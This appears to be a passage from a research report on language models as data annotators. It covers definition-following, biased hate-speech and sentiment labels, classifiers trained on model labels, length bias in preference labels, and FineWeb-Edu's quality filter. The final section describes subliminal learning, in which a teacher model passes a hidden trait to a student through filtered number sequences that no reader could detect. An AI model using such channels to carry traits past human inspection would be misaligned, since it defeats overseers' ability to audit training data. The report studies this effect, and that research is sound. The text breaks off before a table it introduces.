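*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sets up a sharper conflict by giving each definition a label other than its own. For example, a prompt might give the definition of a march under the label "rally". If a news report describes a march, a model that follows the definition should answer "rally", and one that relies on the ordinary meaning of the label should answer "march".

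Mistral 7B, an older open model, mostly used the labels' original meanings. On news reports of protests, it gave the original label 56% of the time and the label required by the prompt 11% of the time. The figures were 21% and 13% for reports of political violence in Pakistan, and 30% and 3% for sentences from party manifestos. Most of its other answers matched neither label. In a smaller test of 200 documents per dataset, Llama 3.3 70B also gave the original label more often than the required one on all three datasets.

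This test is harder than Casanova and colleagues' because it asks a model to use a familiar word for something else. A person given the same instructions might reasonably assume that someone had mixed up the headings. Mishra and colleagues call it a stress test and note that it doesn't show whether a model can learn a new boundary for a category. A model could fail to label a march a "rally" when told to, but still correctly apply a definition of protest that excludes strikes.

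The team also trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on thousands of human labels from each dataset, then repeated the test. Both models became more accurate under the original definitions. Under the rearranged ones, they gave the original label more often than before in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Their rate of following the prompt's definitions rose reliably in only one combination, by 2 points. A developer who trains an annotator on old labels and later revises the definition may therefore keep getting labels that follow the old definition.

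Labelled examples in the prompt had much more influence than definitions. The team measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model is correct when it uses a label with the share of items deserving that label that it finds. When the team rearranged the definitions but kept the examples' original labels, Mistral 7B's average F1 score under the new rules was about 0.02. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 after the team relabelled the examples to match. Mistral could therefore use the words in an unfamiliar way, but changing the definitions alone rarely led it to do so.

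### Fallback labels in Bengali comments

Models that apply definitions only partly could make errors that favour particular labels. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok each labelled a quarter of the comments for topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. People also labelled 500 of the comments, and the table compares how often people and each model used some of the labels.

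| Label | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: "Other" | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |
| Sentiment: "Neutral" | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| Sentiment: "Negative" | 90 | 23 | 29 | 19 | 231 |
| Hateful: "Yes" | 46 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| Sarcastic: "Yes" | 35 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 33 |

People marked 46 comments as hateful, while the models marked 14 on average, or 30% as many. (The paper's text gives a ratio of 0.20, which doesn't match its table.) About nine of the 14 were comments that people had also marked, and the rest were false alarms. The models therefore missed about 37 of the 46.

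Pramanik and colleagues call this "instruction-induced label collapse". "Instruction" refers to the prompt, not to instruction tuning, and the annotation study did not compare base and tuned models. The guidelines required both humans and models to choose "Other", "Neutral" and "No" whenever a comment was ambiguous. The humans still found 46 hateful comments, so this rule can't be the whole explanation. But the models were also prompted to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate". The researchers did not test a prompt without these instructions, so they can't say how much of the bias the instructions caused.

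The models also had to process comments in a spreadsheet and return a completed file, so they may have examined each comment less carefully than if they had received them one at a time.

The guidelines' definition of hate may also have contributed. It covers attacks on "personhood", and one example labels a comment meaning "you are useless" as hateful. Many people would call that an insult but not hate speech. A model that missed such comments could be applying the usual meaning of "hateful" instead of the written definition, but that would not explain the missed sarcasm.

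Claude's labels also contradict the paper's claim that all four models share the pattern. Claude used "Neutral" and "Other" much less often than people did, and "Negative" more than twice as often. It still marked fewer comments as hateful than people did, but about the same number as sarcastic. Averages over the four models don't show this difference.

The four models' agreement was misleading because it came from a shared tendency to answer "No". They nearly always agreed when the answer was "not sarcastic", but their agreement on which comments were sarcastic was no better than chance (kappa of about −0.001).

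### The students trained on those labels

Pramanik and colleagues then trained more than 40 student models on the labels. The best student reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 for hate speech when tested against model labels. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "Yes" and "No", so the rare label counts as much as the common one. Three of the strongest students scored only 0.48 or 0.49 against the 500 human labels for hatefulness.

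A program that always answered "No" would do about as well. Because 46 of the 500 comments were hateful, its F1 score would be 0.95 for "No" and zero for "Yes", an average of 0.48. The students had therefore learned almost nothing that helped them find the comments people considered hateful.

Biased labels are only one possible cause. The same students scored 0.48 or 0.49 against Claude's labels for hatefulness, so they reproduced neither Claude's judgements nor people's. About 95% of the training labels for hatefulness were "No", and the team trained each student on the data only once. A student might have defaulted to "No" after such brief training even if every label had been correct. To measure the effect of the bias, the team would have needed similar students trained on human labels, but 500 such labels were too few for a fair comparison.

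### Models that overuse harmful labels

Other models make the opposite mistake. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small tuned models on English tweets, 500 for hate speech and 860 for offensive language. The table shows the errors they made with a plain prompt.

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets called hateful | Offensive tweets missed | Other tweets called offensive |
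|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Mistral and Qwen overused the hate-speech label. People had marked 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, but Mistral marked 75.2% and Qwen 70.6%. Zephyr underused the offensive label and missed nearly three-quarters of the offensive tweets.

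Zephyr got the overall share of hateful tweets exactly right, at 43.0%, because its errors cancelled out. It missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285.

The prompts named the labels but did not define them, so the experiment shows how these models apply the label "hate speech" by default, not whether they can follow a definition. Some of the apparent errors may come from differences between that default use and the rules the human annotators followed.

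Kotte also had the models label each author's stance on abortion in 280 tweets. Human annotators labelled 67.5% as against abortion, compared with 27.9% for Zephyr and 43.9% for both Mistral and Qwen. All three models overused "none", the label for tweets that take no side, and here they underused the majority class. Kotte calls this neutrality bias, but cautions that the evidence comes from one topic on one platform.

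Changing the prompt style did not solve these problems. When Kotte asked for brief reasoning first, Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion rose to 53.9%, closer to the human figure, but Qwen's fell to 40.7%. A prompt that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate to 37.1%.

### Is there one direction of bias?

An older result suggests that the type of training determines the direction of a model's labelling bias. In their review of abuse detection, Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Zhang, Hangya and Fraser. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which were instruction-tuned, labelled too few comments as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which had also been trained on human preferences, labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. The researchers attributed the under-flagging to training data in which most labels were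 negative, and the over-flagging to safety training that rewarded caution.

This explanation is plausible, but the models came from different developers and differed in much more than their type of tuning. Zephyr is also a counterexample, because it avoided the offensive label more than any other model even though Kotte describes it as heavily trained on preferences. Preference training may encourage over-flagging only when the preferences favour caution, but testing that would require versions of one model trained on different preferences.

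A model can also make both kinds of error on the same task. Kath and colleagues cite research by Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025) in which models relied on surface cues, flagging harmless statements that mentioned sensitive groups and missing abuse that used euphemisms or indirect language. Whether such a model flags too much or too little overall depends on which kind of comment is more common in the dataset.

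These results do not support a general bias toward harmless labels or toward the majority class. "Not hateful" was the most common human label for both the Bengali comments and Kotte's tweets, but all four commercial models overused it on the comments, while Mistral and Qwen greatly underused it on the tweets. Models also do not always favour neutral answers. Most of the models that Inoshita and colleagues tested on Reddit comments chose "neutral" less often than people did, though their prompt, unlike the Bengali one, did not favour that answer.

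Models may still share a bias on a particular task, as all three of Kotte's did on abortion, and a panel of those models would not have corrected it. But the direction of the bias depends on the combination of model, prompt and dataset. Casanova and colleagues' nine models labelled too few comments as toxic when given a narrow definition and too many when given a broad one. A correction that improves labels for one combination can therefore make them worse for another. For example, making models flag more comments might improve ChatGPT's labels for the Bengali comments, but it would make Mistral's labels for English tweets worse.

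## What does a classifier trained on model labels inherit?

A student classifier usually learns its task only from the annotator's labels, and hard labels don't show how close the annotator came to a different answer. The student can copy the annotator's mistakes, but it can also become more accurate than the annotator if it learns the general pattern in the labels and ignores the exceptions.

### How hard labels remove disagreement

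A model annotator that always gives the more likely label affects a student in the same way as the majority votes described earlier. If 60% of people would call each of 100 similar jokes offensive, the annotator labels all 100 "offensive". It would do the same for 100 jokes that 95% of people call offensive, so the student can't learn from the labels that people disagree much more about the first group.

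Soft labels would keep this difference, as long as the annotator's probabilities match people's. Training on soft labels minimises −Σ p × log q, where p is the soft label's probability for an answer and q is the student's. This sum equals the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q. The entropy doesn't depend on the student, and the divergence is zero only when q equals p, so the loss on a 60/40 label is lowest when the student also predicts 60/40.

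*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared hard and soft labels made from human votes by training small classifiers on three datasets: sentence pairs judged for whether one sentence followed from the other, texts rated for politeness, and photographs of animals and objects. Soft labels reduced the classifiers' divergence from the human votes by 13% to 32%. The paper gives 32% as the average, but its results table implies about 20%. Accuracy against the majority vote rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

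The soft-label students were also slightly better at identifying which items people disagree on. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between the entropy of the students' answers and that of people's answers rose from 0.13 to 0.28.

Soft labels from a model may preserve less of the disagreement among people. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) found that models asked for soft labels often gave generic splits such as 90/10 or 80/20. If a model gives 90/10 for a joke that splits people 60/40, a student that matches the label perfectly will still be too certain. Adding worked examples to the prompt does not reliably help. Ni and colleagues found that it improved predictions of disagreement on some datasets and worsened them on others.

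### Why more labels may not help

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, divide a student's error into two parts. Let P be the true distribution of labels for a text, such as the 60/40 split, A the annotator's distribution and Q the student's. Averaged over possible training sets,

expected KL(P‖Q) ≈ KL(P‖A) + expected KL(A‖Q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The term KL(P‖A) is the annotator's own error, which stays the same however many texts it labels. The other term measures how far the student is from the annotator, and it shrinks as the student gets more labels. The formula therefore predicts that the student will improve for a while and then level off at the annotator's error.

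The formula is an approximation. Since log(P/Q) equals log(P/A) + log(A/Q), the exact result for one student is

KL(P‖Q) = KL(P‖A) + KL(A‖Q) + Σ (P − A) × log(A/Q)

The last sum goes to zero as the student comes to match the annotator, so the predicted plateau still occurs. Before that point, the approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose the true split is 60/40, the annotator's is 90/10 and the student's is 80/20. The approximation gives an error of 0.50 bits, but the real error is 0.15 because the omitted sum is −0.35. The student is closer to the true split than the annotator is, and training it to match the annotator exactly would raise its error to 0.45 bits.

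The formula also fails for hard labels on items that people disagree about. If the annotator's distribution is 100/0 and the true human distribution is 60/40, KL(P‖A) is infinite. Total variation distance is finite in this case. The annotator is 0.40 from the human distribution, so a student within 0.05 of the annotator must be at least 0.35 from the human distribution.

### Less accurate and less stable students

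Lu and Smith tested students based on RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model with roughly 130 million parameters. The annotators were the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with three worked examples in each prompt. The table gives the students' average accuracy and macro-F1 over five training runs, in percent.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from 3B model | Labels from 7B model |
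|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 93.8 / 93.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 |
| Product categories | 96.3 / 96.2 | 66.1 / 66.6 | 92.7 / 92.9 |
| Political stance in manifestos | 83.6 / 79.4 | 66.0 / 41.9 | 71.5 / 60.6 |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 91.1 / 75.2 | 86.9 / 65.2 | 83.9 / 56.5 |

Training on model labels did almost no harm to the classifier for film reviews. For product categories, using the larger model's labels avoided most of the damage that the smaller model's labels caused. But for hate speech, the larger model's labels produced the worse classifier, so choosing a bigger model from the same family does not reliably fix the problem.

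Lu and Smith found that the annotators and students did poorly on rare classes, which they compare to a mild form of model collapse. The hate-speech result may have another explanation. In the tests described earlier, Kotte found that Qwen2.5 7B labeled tweets as harmful too readily. If it did the same here, its student would have learned to overuse a rare label, which also lowers macro-F1.

Students trained on model labels also varied more between runs. On the manifestos, the five students trained on reference labels all agreed on 82% of test items, compared with 50% for those trained on the 3B model's labels and 30% for those trained on the 7B model's. On hate speech, the standard deviation of macro-F1 rose from 1.0 point with reference labels to 1.9 and 5.0 points with the two models' labels. A developer who trains a single student on model labels could therefore get an unusually good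 or bad one by chance.

Lu and Smith's formula doesn't show that the annotator's errors amplify the student's, as they suggest. Its second term compares the student only with the annotator, so it would be the same whether or not the annotator was right. They acknowledge having no rigorous explanation of the instability.

Two attempted fixes replaced doubtful labels from the 7B model with human ones. One targeted the labels with the highest entropy, either the top 5% or the top 25%. It raised macro-F1 on hate speech from 56.5 to 61.4, but accuracy fell slightly on every task except film reviews.

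The other fix, which worked much better, was to label each text several times with different examples in the prompt and use a human label wherever the model's answers differed. This raised macro-F1 to 78.0 on the manifestos and about 74 on hate speech, recovering over 90% of the loss on both tasks. The students also became more stable on most measures. The paper's introduction reports weaker results, with the fixes recovering only 60% to 75% of the loss and neither reducing the instability.

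Changing the examples may reveal errors the model makes with high confidence, which an entropy filter would miss. But the number of human labels could also explain part of the difference between the fixes. Lu and Smith did not test whether human labels for the same number of randomly chosen texts would have helped as much.

### Students that matched human-trained ones

The three-model vote on media bias described earlier produced better student models. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, used Zephyr 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B to judge whether the wording of news sentences was biased. They then trained RoBERTa on about 34,000 of the resulting labels and compared it with one trained on about 3,000 human labels from the BABE dataset.

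The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for random guesses. BASIL is a dataset that neither student was trained on.

| Classifier | Training labels | BABE | BASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single annotator (Llama 2 13B) | – | 0.614 | – |
| Vote of the three annotators | – | 0.639 | – |
| Student of the model labels | 34,000 | 0.662 | 0.205 |
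| Student of the model labels | 3,000 | 0.638 | 0.201 |
| Student of the human labels | 3,000 | 0.678 | 0.174 |

The classifier trained on 34,000 model labels scored higher than the vote that produced them, which suggests that it averaged out some of the annotators' errors. With equal numbers of labels, the classifier trained on human labels did better on BABE, but it had the advantage of training on sentences from that dataset. The classifiers trained on model labels did better on BASIL, although all scores there were poor.

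These differences are small, and Horych and colleagues trained each student only once. Human labels also contributed to the success of the students trained on model labels, because the team used BABE to choose the annotators and included up to eight of its human-labelled sentences in each prompt.

The team also edited sentences to test whether the students' labels changed only when they should. Replacing one minority group with another should not change a label, and it left the label unchanged in 89.5% of tests for the human-trained student and 85.2% for the model-trained one. The model-trained student was also slightly less consistent when the edits changed place names or replaced people's names with pronouns. But when the team inserted loaded words, such as "shockingly", into neutral sentences, the model-trained student correctly changed its label to "biased" in 66.4% of tests, compared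 with 41.3% for the human-trained student.

The model-trained student may label sentences "biased" more readily in general, which could explain part of this pattern. On BABE, it found 81% of the biased sentences, compared with 77% for the human-trained student, but more of its "biased" labels were wrong (12.5% against 8.4%). This may be due to the makeup of the training set rather than the model labels. The team had balanced the set so that half its sentences were labeled "biased", whereas only about 10% of sentences in an earlier sample of news articles were biased.

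Using more model labels can partly make up for their lower quality. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) trained four kinds of student model on 1,497 tweets each. Human labels led to F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than model labels. Training on all 11,451 available model labels reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, and those labels cost less than a dollar to produce.

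Classifiers trained on labels from newer models can match or beat those trained on human labels. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained four kinds of classifier to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. With 3,800 labels from either GPT-5.2 or people, three kinds had nearly equal macro-F1 scores, and the fourth scored 0.034 higher with GPT-5.2's labels. With about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four beat their counterparts trained on human labels, by 0.024 to 0.045. This larger set of GPT-5.2 labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the 3,800 human labels. Classifiers trained on Qwen3.5-122B's labels did slightly worse than those trained on human labels when they had 3,800 labels, and about as well when they had 25,000.

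The human labels in this comparison were fairly noisy. Each training label came from one crowd-worker, while each test label was the majority vote of at least three. The results therefore show that GPT-5.2 can replace a single crowd-worker on this task, but not that it can replace a panel.

The prompt also affected the students' scores. GPT-5.2 answered two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. When the team used a single overall question instead, students trained on 3,800 labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower. Some bias remained with the two-question prompt. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 applied the hostile label 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 applied it 55 points more often.

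Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more than 90% confident in 11% to 30% of their errors, and those trained on Qwen3.5's labels in 21% to 39%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels.

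The loss of disagreement could explain this. When many crowd-workers each label different comments, their disagreements remain in the training data as conflicting labels on similar comments. A single model is more likely to label all of those comments the same way. Hakimi and colleagues did not test this explanation. The model-trained students in the comparison also had about 6.5 times as many labels, which could have raised the students' confidence.

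### Which errors a student can average out

Suppose an annotator wrongly labels 200 of 1,000 harmless comments "hateful". If the 200 are scattered among very similar comments with correct labels, a classifier trained on these labels has no feature that separates the two groups. It learns that such comments have a 20% chance of being hateful, so its most likely label for all 1,000 is "not hateful", and it reproduces none of the errors. But if the 200 comments all contain a dialect phrase that the others lack, the classifier can learn that the phrase means "hateful". More labels with the same pattern of errors would strengthen that association.

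*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) turns this idea into a mathematical bound on the student's error. The annotator's mistakes do not have to be random, as long as wrongly labelled texts have many similar texts with correct labels and the student usually gives similar texts the same label. A student that copied a mistake would then also get many of the similar texts wrong, which would raise its training error.

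Which texts a student treats as similar depends on what it already knows. Lang and colleagues give the example of a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy the rule exactly, including its mistakes, while one that starts from a pretrained model's representation of sentences does better than the rule. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple statistical models that a student's broader pretraining can help it learn features that the annotator can't capture.

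Experiments also suggest that patterned errors do more harm than random ones. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT, an older small language model, after training it on news articles with wrong topic labels. When 70% of the English training articles had random wrong labels, accuracy fell by only about 10%. The correct label was still the most common one for each topic, at 30% compared with about 23% for each of the three wrong ones. In Hausa, where keyword rules had mislabelled about half the training texts, accuracy fell by up to 35%. However, the Hausa training set was also much smaller, with 2,045 texts compared with 108,000 in English.

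In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) made a closer comparison, using the same 2,818 training texts each time. Their student model answers multiple-choice questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a support request. With clean labels, it was 86.9% accurate. Changing 20% of the labels to random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when each changed label was instead replaced with one fixed option that is easily confused with the right one. Each result with changed labels comes from a single run, and a language model wrote all the texts and labels, including those in the test set.

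Even the harder errors in that experiment depended only on a message's correct label, not on its wording. The correct label also remained the most common one for every type of message, so a student with enough data could have recovered it. If a model annotator always mislabels messages containing a particular phrase, the student cannot recover their correct label this way.

Averaging can also remove correct labels. If an annotator correctly marks a few sarcastic comments as hateful but the student can't detect sarcasm, the student will treat those labels as exceptions and classify such comments as "not hateful". This can erase rare cases and minority readings, and may partly explain why the students trained on the Bengali labels found so few hateful comments.

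### Classifiers and African-American English

A classifier trained on model labels can easily copy a bias against a dialect, because the dialect's words identify the affected texts. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 to label seven hate-speech datasets and trained classifiers on the labels for each. They then ran the classifiers on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English.

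The classifiers labeled tweets in African-American English as "hate", "offensive", "abuse" and similar categories more often than other tweets. This difference could reflect the tweets' content, but the classifiers also had a higher false positive rate on these tweets, which is better evidence of bias. That rate could understate the bias, because a classifier that repeated the human annotators' mistakes about the dialect would be counted as correct.

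Mentioning the dialect in the prompt did not help. It increased the rate at which tweets in African-American English received the harmful labels.

Classifiers trained on human labels have a similar bias. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) tested classifiers trained on five human-labeled datasets and found that, in almost every case, they flagged tweets associated with Black users more often than tweets associated with white users. One reason was that many tweets in African-American English contained words common in the training examples of hateful or offensive language.

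Replacing model labels with ordinary human ones would therefore not be enough to remove the bias. To find out whether model labels make it worse, researchers would need to train two classifiers of the same design on the same tweets, one with human labels and one with model labels, and compare their false positive rates for each dialect.

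## How does label bias reach the language models trained next?

Model-generated labels affect a new language model at two main points. Filters trained on these labels help select the web pages for its pretraining data, and preference labels later determine which of its responses become more likely. Models can also pick up traits from data even when no reader could find those traits there, and in a few experiments a judge's choices alone were enough to pass them on.

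### Preference labels

In preference training, a model can replace the people who pick the better of two responses. Developers then train on its picks, either directly or through a reward model. In Constitutional AI, an early version that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model used written principles to judge which of two responses was less harmful, while people still judged helpfulness. In 2023, Google researchers reported that reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) worked about as well as human feedback for summaries and dialogue. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from the same year, contains GPT-4's ratings of about 256,000 responses. Developers still use model judgments this way. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude's rankings.

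A slight preference in the annotator can become a strong habit in the trained model. Suppose a model's responses average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and their lengths follow a bell curve. Of two equally good responses, the annotator picks one that is 100 words longer 55% of the time. Under the usual assumption linking rewards to choices, each extra word adds c = log(0.55/0.45)/100, or about 0.002, to the reward. At the optimum, training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), as explained in the section on instruction tuning. For length L and standard deviation σ, this gives

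exp(−(L − 200)²/2σ²) × exp(cL/β) ∝ exp(−(L − 200 − cσ²/β)²/2σ²)

This is the same bell curve, shifted up by cσ²/β words. When β is 0.05, the shift is 100 words. Responses are no better on average, but their average length is now 300 words, which is longer than 98% of the original responses.

Developers who checked the labels could easily miss the cause. Two random responses from the starting model differ by about 56 words on average, so the longer one would win only about 53% of the time. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, that figure has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so it would be hard to distinguish from 50%.

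Human raters with the same slight preference would cause the same shift, but hard labels from a model annotator can make it larger. A judge that gives the longer of two equally good responses a 55% probability of being better will pick it every time, and the reward model will learn a much larger bonus for length. The calculation also applies to other features that vary by degree, such as familiar wording.

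### Safety labels that depend on the annotator

The developer's choice of annotator also affects what a trained model learns. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* found that pairs of model annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of safety items. The items were responses from the public dataset BeaverTails about drugs, weapons and banned substances. The annotators were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three Qwen models with four to eight billion parameters. Even models from the same family disagreed this often.

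Some of this disagreement probably comes from the task, since BeaverTails has no detailed guide to what counts as unsafe. But the labels were partly predictable. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* also describes simple models that predict each annotator's labels from a list of 483 concepts, such as ammunition. These models correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the annotators' labels on new items. A language model trained on one annotator's labels could learn such patterns too. The researchers measured how much the labels vary with the annotator, but they did not train language models on them to see how much the models would vary.

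### Filtering web pages by model-generated scores

Quality labels act earlier than preference labels, when developers choose the text for pretraining. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset mentioned at the start of this report:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, building up each score criterion by criterion.
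2. The developers trained a small classifier on 410,000 of the scores and checked it on the other 50,000.
3. They ran the classifier over FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens, rounded its scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.82 at that cut-off, but this measures only its agreement with Llama. Some of the filter's preferences were deliberate. For example, the prompt focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because Llama might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages.

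The developers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Filtering improved results on their main measures, raising the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46% to 57%.

Developers still use both the data and the recipe. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, and *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies the same educational prompt to 500,000 German pages, with Llama-3.3-70B as the annotator. According to *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), the developers of a similar filter for Portuguese asked about narrow qualities, such as educational value, because asking for overall "text quality" could produce inconsistent labels. The recipe also doesn't require a model annotator. The developers of Solar Open, another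 language model, trained their educational classifier on human labels, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026).

### Which topics and sites survive

FineWeb-Edu's developers compared 50,000 pages from before and after filtering. The filter increased the share of pages about education, history, culture and politics, and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment, travel and real estate.

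This change in topics seems to produce most of the filter's benefit. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format, then copied FineWeb-Edu's mixture of the two while choosing pages at random within each group. The copy recovered 84% of the filter's average gain on benchmarks and 73% of its gain on MMLU. Llama's scores therefore helped mainly by favouring certain kinds of page, and much less by finding the better pages within each kind. Restoring the original mix of topics would probably remove much of the gain on these benchmarks. However, a mixture that suits academic questions may not suit a model meant for other uses, such as legal or business work.

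Another classifier would have kept different sites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared FineWeb-Edu's classifier with the DCLM classifier, which gives high scores to informative pages more generally. Only 368 web domains appeared in both classifiers' lists of the top 1,000 sources of high-quality pages.

The effect can also change with the size of the trained model. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on RefinedWeb, another web collection. At 240 million parameters, the FineWeb-Edu models were 5.0 percentage points more accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but at a billion parameters they were 4.4 points less accurate. The two collections differ in more than the educational filter, so the filter may not explain either difference.

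### Writing style and dialect

The filter also responds to how a page presents its information. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their content. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose by about 0.4.

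Even a shift of 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5 can change which pages pass FineWeb-Edu's filter, which has a cut-off of 3. About 6% of the pages scored 2 or less in their original form and passed after rewriting. A style that lowers scores would instead cause some pages to fail. If scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1, about 9.7% of pages would reach 2.5, which rounds up to 3. Lowering every score by 0.3 would reduce that to 5.5%.

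Clearer organisation may make a page more educational, so part of the increase could be justified. To check the scores of Llama 3.1 70B itself, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to score 100 pages with the original prompt, three students to a page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below Llama's. This suggests that the classifier learned some of its tendency to overrate pages from Llama's labels, but the gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary pages. The team chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, and included equal numbers at each level of Llama's scores. High scores are rare on the web, so the sample contained unusually many pages that Llama might have overrated.

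FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, contains almost no text in African-American English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search 12 pretraining collections for the dialect. The classifier found it in about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, the lowest share of any collection and about 30 times lower than in FineWeb.

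The counts are rough. Three native speakers checked documents that the classifier had picked out of another collection and found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the documents were lists of search terms or artists' names. Content also explains part of the drop, because much of the dialect's online text is song lyrics and social media posts, which an educational filter would remove in any dialect.

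Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality on equal numbers of web pages in African-American English and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African-American English pages. The team did not match the pages by topic, so the test can't distinguish bias against the dialect from bias against the topics of those pages. Researchers could distinguish the two by scoring the same passages in both dialects.

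*The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting tweets in African-American English than one trained on unfiltered FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu model was also worse on Reddit and 4chan, but better on Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. The filter therefore made the model worse at predicting informal writing in general, which may hurt speakers of a dialect that appears online mostly in informal writing more than others.

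### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on traits that, unlike missing topics or dialects, a reader couldn't notice in its output. They named this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model is instructed, for example, to love cats, and then continues lists of random numbers. Software discards any answer that contains something other than numbers. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction, and may then name cats as its favourite animal much more often than before.

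Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in open ones. They did not find it between models with different starting weights, and their explanation relies on teacher and student sharing a starting point. A simplified version goes as follows. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + δ the teacher's weights, where δ is the small change that created its love of cats. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

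δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

which can't be negative. Matching the teacher on any material, even numbers, therefore moves the student at least slightly toward the teacher's weights, unless the two already give the same outputs. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex this addition can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect faded at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

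The effect also depended on the prompt. A student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers at the best LoRA rank when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in 13% without a system prompt. The team could not check whether LoRA explains the strongest original results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes its models.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute both the need for a shared starting model and the LoRA explanation. They used small base models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. The preference still transferred when they trained all of Pythia-160M's weights, so transfer doesn't require LoRA.

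The table shows their results with number sequences. The controls are students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The last column covers only students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did.

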